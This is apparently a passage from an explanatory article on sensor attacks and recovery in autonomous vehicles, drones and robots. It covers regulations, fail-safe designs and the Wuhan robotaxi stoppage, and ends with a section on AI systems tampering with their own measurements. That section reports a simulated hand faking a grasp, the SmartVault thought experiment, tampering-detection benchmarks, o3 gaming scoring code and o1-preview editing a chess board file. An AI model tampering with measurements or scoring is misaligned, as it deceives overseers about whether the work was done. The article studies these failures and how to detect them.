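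UNECE's wording is much firmer for some sensor threats than for others. Vehicles "shall" verify that the messages they receive are authentic and unaltered, and manufacturers must protect cryptographic keys. But measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network only "should be considered", and comparing data from different sources "could" reduce the risk of manipulated sensor data. UNECE also lists replaced sensors, and a magnet used to mislead a gearbox sensor, among the threats to assess. For these, it requires measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which may not help much against a magnet held outside the housing.

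Authentication isn't always possible. The regulation says vehicles should detect forged GNSS messages by checking their authenticity, but ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature. If a listed measure isn't sufficient, the manufacturer has to find another suitable one, such as comparing GNSS readings with those from the inertial sensors.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires factory robots and other machines to have protection against accidental and intentional corruption of safety-critical software and data. The same applies to hardware that carries signals relevant to accessing that software. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in the software or, where relevant, in this hardware, whether authorized or not. Its control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for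 it.

The regulation requires logs of interventions and safety-software versions to cover five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. These records may be used only to show an authority that the machine complies. They could help an authority reconstruct an attack months later, but the logs don't have to raise an alarm. The regulation takes effect on January 20, 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

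Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Where appropriate, the systems must also have measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail.

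None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and changed which machines they cover:

- For AI that the Act lists as high-risk by use, the rules apply from December 2, 2027. This includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.
- For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.
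- For machinery, including factory robots, Article 15 won't apply directly. The European Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

Cars and aircraft also have their own rules, and lawmakers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing them. A driverless shuttle in the EU therefore gets its current binding cybersecurity duties from Regulation 155 rather than Article 15.

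Systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A water company could therefore run an older AI safety component for years without having to meet Article 15. EUROGIP notes that the effect on machinery will depend on what the Commission writes.

### What standards and guidance add

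ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main engineering standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. It requires manufacturers to identify what an attacker could target, rate the risks, set security goals and test whether the design meets them. They must also agree on responsibilities with suppliers and keep monitoring for weaknesses until support for the vehicle ends. The standard doesn't prescribe particular seals, tags or sensors.

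Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. Regulation 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge that approval staff should have. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation's requirements as mapping closely to the standard, so a manufacturer that follows the standard has done much of the work needed for approval, but doesn't get it automatically.

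CISA's guidance for industrial plants is also explicitly voluntary. Its strongest warning is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. It advises operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. It also advises that staff practise checking the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. If the software reports that a pump is running normally, a technician may still feel it shaking, and a network intruder cannot alter that evidence.

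The guidance also asks operators to compare expected false alarms with the base rate of real events, as in the earlier example where only 1% of alarms were correct. CISA warns that erroneous alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. None of the binding rules described here sets a maximum false-alarm rate, a minimum detection rate or a number of independent sensors, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify these figures.

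## What should the machine do when the alarm sounds?

An alarm tells a machine that some of its information is wrong. The machine may then have to identify the bad sensor, and it has to recover, which means returning to safe movement without the false readings. A system can do the first job well and still fail at the next. Dash, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PID-Piper*, tested four methods on simulated drones and rovers under attack. All four detected every attack, but two of them didn't complete a single mission afterwards. (Their designers had built those two only for detection, and Dash and colleagues added the recovery step.)

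### Finding the bad sensor

If GNSS and lidar matching agreed a moment ago but suddenly disagree, dead reckoning can show which of them is wrong. This works only briefly, because dead reckoning's own error soon grows too large.

Identifying which sensor is wrong is harder when one estimator combines all the sensors. A false GNSS position pulls the estimate away from the true position, so the correct lidar position also has a large residual. Running a separate estimator for each group of sensors that could be correct, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

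Identifying the wrong sensor as faulty can be worse than identifying none. The Airbus near Bilbao would have been safer if its computers had reported a conflict between its angle sensors instead of rejecting the only one that worked.

The machine can also move slightly to see how each sensor responds. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested this in a simulation of a controller that balances a pole, with 50 runs for each type of attack. The version that added small probing commands let the pole fall less often than the passive version, which only monitored the alarms, especially when two sensors were under attack. The passive version still classified one sensor as under attack a second after that attack had ended, because it couldn't distinguish it from another attack still under way. Every older method in the comparison let the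 pole fall in all runs of the longer attacks.

### Four responses

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the sensor | Correct identification, and enough good sensors left | The machine excludes a working sensor |
| Continue briefly on a model | A correct estimate from just before the alarm | The error grows until the estimate is useless |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | A state from which that controller can still recover | The switch comes too late |
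| Reach a minimal-risk condition | A safe place or state within reach | Stopping creates a new danger |

A minimal-risk condition is the safest state the machine can reach when it can't continue normally. A machine may use several of these responses in turn. The shuttle could exclude GNSS and carry on with lidar matching. If the lidar also fails, it could rely on its wheel and inertial sensors for a few seconds while it stops at the side of the road.

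### The shuttle's time budget

The shuttle travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². If the monitor takes half a second to detect a false reading, the distance from the start of the false reading to a standstill is

$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30\text{ m}.$$

Finding the bad sensor takes another 0.3 seconds and building up brake pressure takes 0.2 seconds, which together add 7.5 m, for a total of 37.5 m. If the shuttle can rely on only 40 m of clear road ahead, all the delays must total less than about 1.2 seconds. The cumulative-sum test from the section on runtime monitors took 1.6 seconds to detect a 1 m error, so on its own it would be too slow here.

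Slowing down is often the best first response, because it helps no matter which sensor is wrong. At 10 m/s, the machine travels 5 m during the half-second delay and 10 m while braking, for a total of 15 m, half the original 30 m. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) evaluates attack detectors by how much of the journey the robot spends at an unsafe speed, as well as by the error in its estimated position.

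### Continuing without a trusted position

Suppose the alarm means that the shuttle can trust neither GNSS nor lidar matching. It still has its wheel encoder and inertial sensors. An error of 1% in the wheel encoder adds 15 cm per second along the lane, but the sideways error matters more. If the shuttle's estimated heading is off by $\psi_0$ when the alarm sounds, and its gyroscope adds a further heading error of $\omega$ every second, the sideways error after $t$ seconds is

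$$e(t) = v\left(\psi_0\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega\,t^2\right),$$

with both angles in radians. The table uses $\psi_0 = 0.2$ degrees and $\omega = 0.1$ degrees per second, on a straight road.

| Time since alarm | Error along the lane | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.15 m | 0.07 m |
| 3 s | 0.45 m | 0.27 m |
| 5 s | 0.75 m | 0.59 m |
| 10 s | 1.5 m | 1.8 m |

The shuttle uses up its 0.75 m margin after 5.8 seconds. A gyroscope ten times as good would extend this only to about 11 seconds, because the initial heading error remains.

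Hard braking stops the shuttle in three seconds with a sideways error of only 12 cm, but it could throw standing passengers to the floor. A gentler stop at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 56 m. The sideways error then reaches 44 cm, which is less than it would be at constant speed because the shuttle covers less ground. The shuttle can wait about 1.8 seconds before starting the gentle stop. That may be long enough to recheck the lidar, but not to drive on to the next platform.

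All of this assumes that the estimate was correct when the alarm sounded. If the false reading had already pulled it half a metre sideways, most of the margin would be gone. The software can save its recent estimates, go back to one from before the attack and recalculate from there without the bad sensor. This works for a sudden jump but may fail for a slow drift, which can start before the oldest saved estimate.

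### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose best controller is too complicated to verify. That controller operates the machine as long as a simpler one could still take over and keep it safe. The design suits learned policies well because nobody has to verify the policy itself.

For the shuttle approaching a closed gate, it works as follows:

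1. The designers define what must never happen, which here is reaching the gate while moving.
2. They write a simple safety controller that only applies the brakes, and verify it thoroughly.
3. They calculate the recoverable region, the set of all distances and speeds from which this controller can still stop in time.
4. While the shuttle drives, the complicated controller proposes a command every tenth of a second.
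5. The switch calculates the worst state the shuttle could be in at the next check. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes ahead.
6. If not, the safety controller takes over immediately, while braking still works.

Suppose the shuttle can accelerate at up to $a = 2$ m/s² and brake at $b = 5$ m/s², and the switch checks every $T = 0.1$ seconds. A command may go ahead only if the distance to the gate satisfies

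$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 15 m/s, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.01 + 23.1, or about 24.6 m. Switching when the shuttle is 22 m from the gate would be too late, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

The switch also needs accurate values of $d$ and $v$. If a false position makes the gate seem 8 m further away than it is, the safety controller takes over at a true distance of 16.6 m, and the shuttle hits the gate at almost 28 km/h. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but against a bad sensor only if the designers allow for one. They can do this by adding the largest possible position error to the required distance. If an attacker can make that error arbitrarily large, the switch needs its own sensor, such as the short-range radar on the separate brake controller described in the previous section.

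Larger margins lead to more needless takeovers. In traffic, a switch that always kept room to stop for a stationary object would brake whenever the vehicle ahead was 20 m away, even though that vehicle can't stop instantly. Designers therefore have to include the other vehicle's motion in the calculation, which makes the switch more complex.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its backup used control rules from the older 747, which had been in use for decades.

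### Tests with software sensors

In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) gave every physical sensor a software copy that calculates what the sensor should report. If the two differ too much over a short window, the controller switches to the software copy. It returns to the physical sensor only after the difference has stayed below a second, lower limit for a set number of checks.

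Code inside the vehicle simulated continuous attacks. In light or moderate wind, the simulated drone stayed within its error limit for at least ten seconds after recovery began, but strong wind shortened this considerably. When an attack on a real drone hit all three gyroscopes, recovery lasted only about three seconds. Adding estimates from the accelerometers and magnetometers extended it. In 20 missions without an attack, recovery never started by mistake. Choi and colleagues present the method as a way to prevent an immediate crash and gain time for an emergency response, which is a fair description given how briefly recovery lasts.

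In another test, a rover received a GPS position with a small, steady error and drifted to the right. The monitor detected the error only when the rover turned, because the attacker hadn't predicted the turn. Recovery stopped the drift but couldn't undo it, partly because the design resets the software sensor to the physical one at the start of every window. The reset keeps the software sensor from diverging from the true value, but it also copies any false reading that hasn't yet caused an alarm.

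### PID-Piper

PID-Piper was designed to help the vehicle finish its mission as well as avoid a crash. It uses a neural network trained to imitate the vehicle's normal controller but to react less strongly to disturbed readings. When the network's output differs too much from the controller's, the network takes control until the attack ends.

In simulation, 25 of 30 attacked missions succeeded, meaning that the vehicle ended within 10 m of its destination, and none crashed. The five failures came from attacks near the end of a mission, when the network had too little time to correct the course. With the team's own version of the software sensors, four of 30 missions succeeded and 11 crashed or stalled. The gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods, because software sensors were designed to work for seconds and the missions took about three minutes. As an example of the attacks,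 an early experiment with a real drone used false GPS data in bursts of three to five seconds throughout a one-minute flight.

Dash and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for PID-Piper, but they count a needless recovery as a false positive only if it makes the mission fail. PID-Piper started three needless recoveries in 30 missions without an attack, or about two per hour of flight. The software sensors started six, and three of those missions failed.

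Two false alarms per hour would be intolerable if each one stopped a shuttle in traffic, but they would matter much less if the vehicle kept moving normally. *Chameleon* (2026) makes a similar argument about software attacks. Its method replaces a compromised part of the program with a trained imitation, so a false alarm causes only a slight deviation. Operators should therefore consider the effect of a needless recovery as well as how often it happens.

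### More recent work

Later work focuses more on diagnosis and on where the vehicle ends up. Dash, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, identify the attacked sensors first and report successful recovery in 93% of cases. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, add the mission's limits on altitude, speed and permitted area, because avoiding a crash by flying into closed airspace shouldn't count as recovery.

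*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that descends because of a false GNSS altitude. The system detects that the altitude doesn't fit the motor commands and replaces it with a prediction from a physical model, and the drone climbs back. The system recovered more often than the older methods it was compared with. According to the paper, earlier recovery methods also have a practical weakness because they need someone to choose a safe destination before the flight.

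A model alone can't keep a drone on course for long, so the most promising results come from finding another source of position. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies an attack that shifts a whole group of drones together, which leaves the distances between them correct. To recover, a few drones use a trusted position from another source, and the rest work out their positions from those. In simulations of a 400-second attack, the false positions were off by up to 3.6 m and the recovered ones by about 0.5 m. In a separate test with eight simulated drones, the error was 10.1 m without recovery and 0.39 m with it. The error after recovery rose from 0.31 m when a quarter of the sources gave false positions to 2.27 m when half did.

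*TRACER* (2026) covers cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. It simulated six types of attack ten times each. Every attack lasted 300 time steps, and recovery started in all 60 runs. I'd be careful with that 100% because it measures whether recovery started, not whether the car stayed safe. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a system that misses a quarter of attacks of that type.

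### When stopping is dangerous

An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its minimal-risk condition is continued stable flight followed by a landing. Airline crews are trained to respond to lost speed readings by holding a known nose angle and engine power, which together give a roughly known speed. This is a manual version of continuing on a model's estimate in place of a sensor reading. A multirotor drone can hover, but only while its motion sensors work well and its battery lasts. The safety of a forced landing depends on what is below.

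Cars can stop, but they can't do so safely everywhere. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision, so it tried to pull over to a safer position and dragged her about 6 m, injuring her further.

The largest known case of stopped robotaxis in China occurred in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. At around 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped on the road (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Local media said some passengers were stuck for almost two hours.

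The doors opened, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026)). Police reported no injuries. Wang mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026)).

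Police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal-risk response, a stop in the lane. That would explain why so many stopped at once, but it is unconfirmed. Baidu had still not published the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

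If the commentary is right, every car may have followed its design, but the design was wrong for a fleet. Stopping one car in its lane may be acceptable, but 100 cars stopping together block the roads that recovery crews need. Ten crews, each taking half an hour per car, would need five hours to clear them. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require cars to use their own systems to handle lost or unstable connections, instead of relying on remote staff. A car with working sensors could then at least leave the ring road before it stopped.

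### Setting off the alarm on purpose

If a machine stops when its monitor detects a false reading, an attacker can halt the service with an obviously false one, and a more sensitive monitor can make this easier. The attacker avoids most of the difficulties described in earlier sections, such as making two sensors agree or staying below a threshold.

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that driverless cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. Aircraft face a similar problem when forged GNSS signals trigger terrain warnings and crews respond by climbing steeply.

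The effects of a stop can last long after the stop itself. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service for about four months. China also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Nobody has said that the Wuhan stoppage was an attack, but an attack that caused a similar stoppage could have similar effects.

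The best defence is to match the response to the evidence. If GNSS alone fails, the shuttle can exclude it and slow down. It can reserve a full stop for when it has no trusted position left or an independent sensor detects an obstacle. An attack on GNSS alone would then slow the shuttle rather than block the road. This approach carries some risk, because the independent sensors might also be wrong.

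Designers have to protect the return to normal operation too. If the machine trusts a sensor again as soon as its readings look right, an attacker can pause, wait for the machine to start using the sensor again, and resume the attack. Each round gives the attacker another half-second or so before detection. Requiring a longer period of good readings after each alarm limits these repeated attacks, but it also excludes a sensor with a harmless loose connection for longer.

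### What people can do in time

Choi and colleagues cite studies in which drivers needed about three to seven seconds to take back control of a highly automated car. The shuttle travels 45 to 105 m in that time. A remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive and work out what is happening, so a person can't prevent the collision. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop on its own, but it lets the car act immediately after a severe failure.

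People are more useful once the machine is in a stable state. A remote operator can recognise an unusual scene, approve a way around it or talk to the passengers, as when an operator guided the Zoox car in reverse out of the smoke. This depends on the connection and on how many cars need help at once. If 100 cars stop, five operators are on duty and each call takes three minutes, the last passenger waits almost an hour. In Wuhan, one passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone.

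An operator can do more with a specific alarm message. From "GNSS excluded, driving on lidar, stopping at the next lay-by", the operator can tell what has failed, what the shuttle is using instead and whether anyone needs to act, whereas "Position error" means they have to investigate. If there are too many false alarms, staff may learn to dismiss even clear messages.

Pilots usually have more time, since an aircraft at cruising height can fly for minutes without an exact position. EASA recommends that airlines include jamming and spoofing in crew training and keep procedures that don't rely on GNSS. It also asks air navigation providers to keep ground-based radio beacons and landing systems working. Air traffic controllers can give a crew headings to fly if they can locate the aircraft without relying on its GNSS receiver, for example by radar.

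## What if the AI system itself interferes with its sensors?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to only appear to grasp it. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a written scoring rule. An evaluator watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A program worked out a reward that explained those choices, and the robot learned whatever behaviour increased the reward. The hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

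The camera worked correctly throughout. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The problem was a simple case of measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes its measurements look good without achieving the outcome they were meant to measure.

The hand started with random movements, and training strengthened the ones that evaluators preferred. A movement that only looked like a grasp earned the same approval as a real one and was probably easier to find, so the behavior could emerge without any intent to deceive.

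### How this differs from an outside attack

The AI system already controls the machine, so it can use ordinary movements to change what the sensors record, whereas an outside attacker first has to reach a sensor, its signal or its data link. The system may also receive every measurement that engineers use to judge it, and its training rewards good readings whatever their cause. A security monitor that looks for intruders won't detect this interference, because every command comes from the authorised controller.

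Suppose engineers train the shuttle's policy to finish its route with as few alarms as possible, and the monitor skips its GNSS check wherever tall buildings make GNSS unreliable. Streets with tall buildings then produce fewer alarms because the monitor checks less, so the policy may learn to prefer them even though the shuttle is no safer there.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this problem into a thought experiment. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. An AI system operates a building called the SmartVault, which has many sensors and moving parts and protects a diamond from thieves. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

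1. A planning program proposes many possible sequences of actions.
2. A trained model predicts what the cameras would show after each one.
3. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people.

One sequence might lock a door before the thief arrives. Another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both lead to footage of a diamond, so the third step can't distinguish between them.

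To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the model probably has to take the picture into account. Its internal values may therefore contain the fact that the camera no longer shows the real diamond, even though nobody can see this in the footage. The discussion *Core assumptions of ELK* sets out the resulting question, which is how to train the model to report what it "knows" about events off screen. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

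### When another camera helps

A second camera at a different angle would expose the picture. The system could then replace the diamond with a glass copy, which might fool both cameras. A scale would detect the copy if its weight didn't match the diamond's, and a heat probe would detect it even if the weights matched, because diamond conducts heat far better than glass.

Each of these sensors helps because its reading still depends on whether the diamond is there. If the system can make every sensor give the reading it would give with the diamond present, adding a hundred more cameras under its control wouldn't help. This is the most extreme case of the limit described in the section on voting.

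Extra sensors can still make tampering less rewarding before that point. Suppose honest protection succeeds on 80% of nights, while fooling each sensor takes a separate trick that works 90% of the time. If training rewards every night on which all the sensors show a diamond, faking is rewarded on 90% of nights with one sensor, 81% with two and 73% with three, so with three sensors honest protection is rewarded more often. But if the system can falsify all three with one trick through a shared network, faking is still rewarded on 90% of nights.

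The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that when tampering is easier than achieving the goal, developers could accidentally build powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt their measurements.

Engineers can also leave one sensor out of training and use it only as a check. According to *Some hacky ELK ideas*, this works best when the sensor measures something the others ignore and faking its readings takes work unrelated to faking theirs. The scale would be a good choice if training used only cameras. But if engineers retrain the system whenever the scale shows a problem, training also rewards good scale readings, and the scale gradually stops being an independent check.

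### Why good reports don't teach the difference

Another idea is to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People watch the footage from many nights and supply the correct answers. At least two rules could fit those answers:

- Say yes if the diamond is there.
- Say yes if a person watching the footage would think it is there.

Both rules give the same answer on an ordinary night. They differ when the system has faked every reading, but then the people supplying the answers are fooled too, so they label the theft "yes", which fits the second rule and contradicts the first. Leaving out every doubtful night removes the wrong labels, but it also removes the examples that could separate the two rules, so more footage of the same kind doesn't help.

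The same applies to rewards. If training gives one point whenever all the sensors show a diamond, the AI system earns that point whether it protects the diamond or fakes every reading.

The model might still learn the first rule, either because it is simpler or because training happens to favour it. But engineers can't tell from the reported outcomes alone which rule the model has learned. To find out, they need either some cases where they know the truth independently or a way to detect the difference inside the model.

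### The first benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research tried to combine the two in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of one outcome. When all the measurements are good, an example is a "real positive" if the outcome is also good and a "fake positive" if the outcome is bad.

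| Task | Measurements | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short computer programs) | Three printed checks of the vault's contents | The program removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, phone call to the bank, transaction records | The AI in the story misleads the auditor instead of earning the money |
| Edited texts | Three properties that an edit should add if a condition is met | Other edits add similar properties |
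| Program correctness | Several test cases | A wrong program passes every test |

The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal values, to separate real positives from fake ones. They had no labelled fakes to train it on, because in practice nobody would know which positives were fake.

Their best method on most of the tasks used failed tampering to train a probe. If an AI system alters one of two cameras and misses the other, the footage conflicts. The probe learned to distinguish examples with conflicting measurements from examples known to be free of tampering. The team hoped it would also recognise fully successful tampering, where all the measurements agreed.

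The team scored the probes on how often they ranked a real positive above a fake one, where guessing scores 0.5. For the vault, this probe scored 0.93 and two other methods scored 0.91 and 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how good these scores are. Its results section describes the methods as well short of a probe trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists four methods as coming close.

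A score of 0.93 still leaves many errors. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fake positives would also flag about a third of the real ones.

The other tasks were harder. On the stories, the best probe clearly beat the simple methods but was far from perfect. On program correctness, no method beat the simplest ones. Roger and colleagues suggest this may be because conflicting measurements in that task are weak evidence of tampering. A program can fail one test and pass another because of an ordinary mistake.

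The best method broke down when the researchers added a note to each story saying whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. This was apparently because the probe had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether tampering had occurred.

### Later detection results

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reused two of the four tasks. The same probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the earlier work. They suspect that small differences in how the underlying models were trained caused the gap, and they caution against comparing the figures directly, so the higher scores are not good evidence of progress.

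Their own method, ACE, doesn't need failed tampering attempts. It trains two classifiers that must agree on the trusted examples but disagree on some of the others. One may then learn to detect good measurements and the other good outcomes. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault and beat the simple methods by a wide margin on the stories, though the probe was best on both.

This could be useful against a system skilled enough to leave no half-finished attempts. But ACE needs an estimate of how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues set a minimum of 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake. An operator wouldn't know the true rate, and the team calls its way of estimating it somewhat ad hoc.

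Other researchers look for any unusual process inside a model, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes it as a way to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. The research group EleutherAI tested a related task using models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector separated the two behaviors with an average score of 0.95. That is encouraging, but a model that switches methods in response to a name may be much easier to detect than one that fakes a measurement.

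*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates whether each new output depends on the model's parameters in the same way as a set of trusted examples. It treats a mismatch as a sign that a different internal process produced the output.

### The examples that everyone has to trust

All these methods require some examples in which engineers know the measurements are right. For the vault, these might be nights when a guard checked the diamond by hand. Some AI systems learn first by imitating people and later by pursuing rewards. For these systems, Roger and colleagues suggest taking examples from the imitation stage, when people may understand the system's actions well enough to rule out tampering.

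If some of the trusted examples contain hidden tampering, the detector learns to treat that tampering as normal. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the examples contain tampering, engineers have to check about 300 at random and find no tampering in any of them.

The trusted examples can also be correct but cover too few situations. If the guard checked the vault only on quiet nights, a detector may flag an honest response to a new kind of burglary because it looks unfamiliar.

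Physical machines have an advantage here because people can often check the result directly. Someone can lift the cup that a robot has reported as packed, or measure the shuttle's distance from the kerb. Checking is even easier in simulation, because a simulator normally records where every object is. OpenAI deliberately trained its robots without a written scoring rule, but engineers could have used those records to check whether the hand was really holding the item.

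### What AI systems have done so far

The clearest evidence comes from software. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring system in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, when asked to write a fast program, o3 returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with the measurement of the program's running time. On a larger set of software tasks, METR found this behaviour in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought the rate might be higher in the first set partly because the model could see the scoring code.

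METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of these solutions was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model therefore probably didn't misunderstand the task, though its answers don't show that it planned to deceive anyone.

Palisade Research, another non-profit, reported a similar case in February 2025. It told OpenAI's o1-preview to win against a strong chess program, and the model sometimes changed the file that recorded the pieces' positions. A robot would be doing much the same thing if it altered its record of where objects were.

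None of these cases involved a deployed vehicle, drone, robot or industrial plant whose AI disturbed its own sensors to score well. The robot hand was simulated, the benchmarks consisted of text, and o3 and o1-preview were working on software. The accidents described in earlier sections had other causes, such as ice, miscalibration and faulty software. However, accident records are unlikely to reveal successful tampering, because the readings would look normal.

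The closest case in a deployed machine is Volkswagen's diesel cars, though people designed the deception. In 2015, US regulators accused the company of using software that detected emissions tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the excess by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, which the software wasn't designed to detect.

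### Are independent checks enough?

The case for relying on independent sensors and inspections is strong for today's machines. A driverless shuttle's driving policy can steer, accelerate and brake, but it usually can't rewrite a separate radar's readings. If engineers freeze the policy before deployment, it also can't learn new behavior from rewards on the road. People can easily check the most important results, such as whether the shuttle hit something or stopped at its platform.

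Inspections can also make tampering unprofitable during training. Suppose honest protection of the diamond earns one point on 80% of nights and nothing on the rest. Faking always fools the cameras and earns one point, unless an inspector opens the vault and finds it empty, which costs ten points. If inspectors open the vault on a random fraction $p$ of nights, the average reward for faking is

$$(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p.$$

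This is less than 0.8 once $p$ exceeds about 1.8%, or roughly one night in 55. The calculation assumes that the system can't predict the inspections or fool the inspector, and that it tries faking often enough during training to be penalized for it.

Those assumptions may weaken as AI systems become more capable. A warehouse robot that can clean camera lenses, move shelves and update its own software has many more ways to affect its measurements than a shuttle. Inspectors may also find the work harder to judge, for example if an AI system designs a chemical process that no engineer on site fully understands.

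Roger and colleagues use a power plant as an example of a task people could still supervise. An AI system might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or tamper with the meters. People can measure these results soon afterwards, and the grid operator has its own meters. In the online discussion of *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a reader asked what would happen if the system acted where no one was measuring. The reply was that a long series of such actions would probably have measurable effects early on, but an escape in only a few steps would be a different and more serious kind of failure.

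A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that robust, redundant measurements can't be built for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. That seems too pessimistic for machines that carry passengers or generate electricity, because their main results are physical and mostly appear quickly. The argument is more convincing for tasks such as long-term research, where nobody may know for years whether the work was good.

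The detectors might fill some of this gap, but their benchmark scores may not hold up against a system that gains from avoiding them. Roger and colleagues used fixed examples and didn't train an AI system to avoid detection. If engineers reward a system for passing the detector, the detector becomes another measurement that the system can learn to satisfy without doing the task.

Inspections also come too late when an action can't be undone, such as releasing toxic gas from a plant. Roger and colleagues suggest predicting the measurements before an action and checking the prediction for tampering, but this works only if both the prediction and the detector are reliable in rare, dangerous cases. A separate safety controller, like those in the section on tampering, is safer where designers can define the danger in advance, such as too much pressure in a tank. Engineers need to check that the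 AI system still can't access this controller whenever they give the system new tools or network access.
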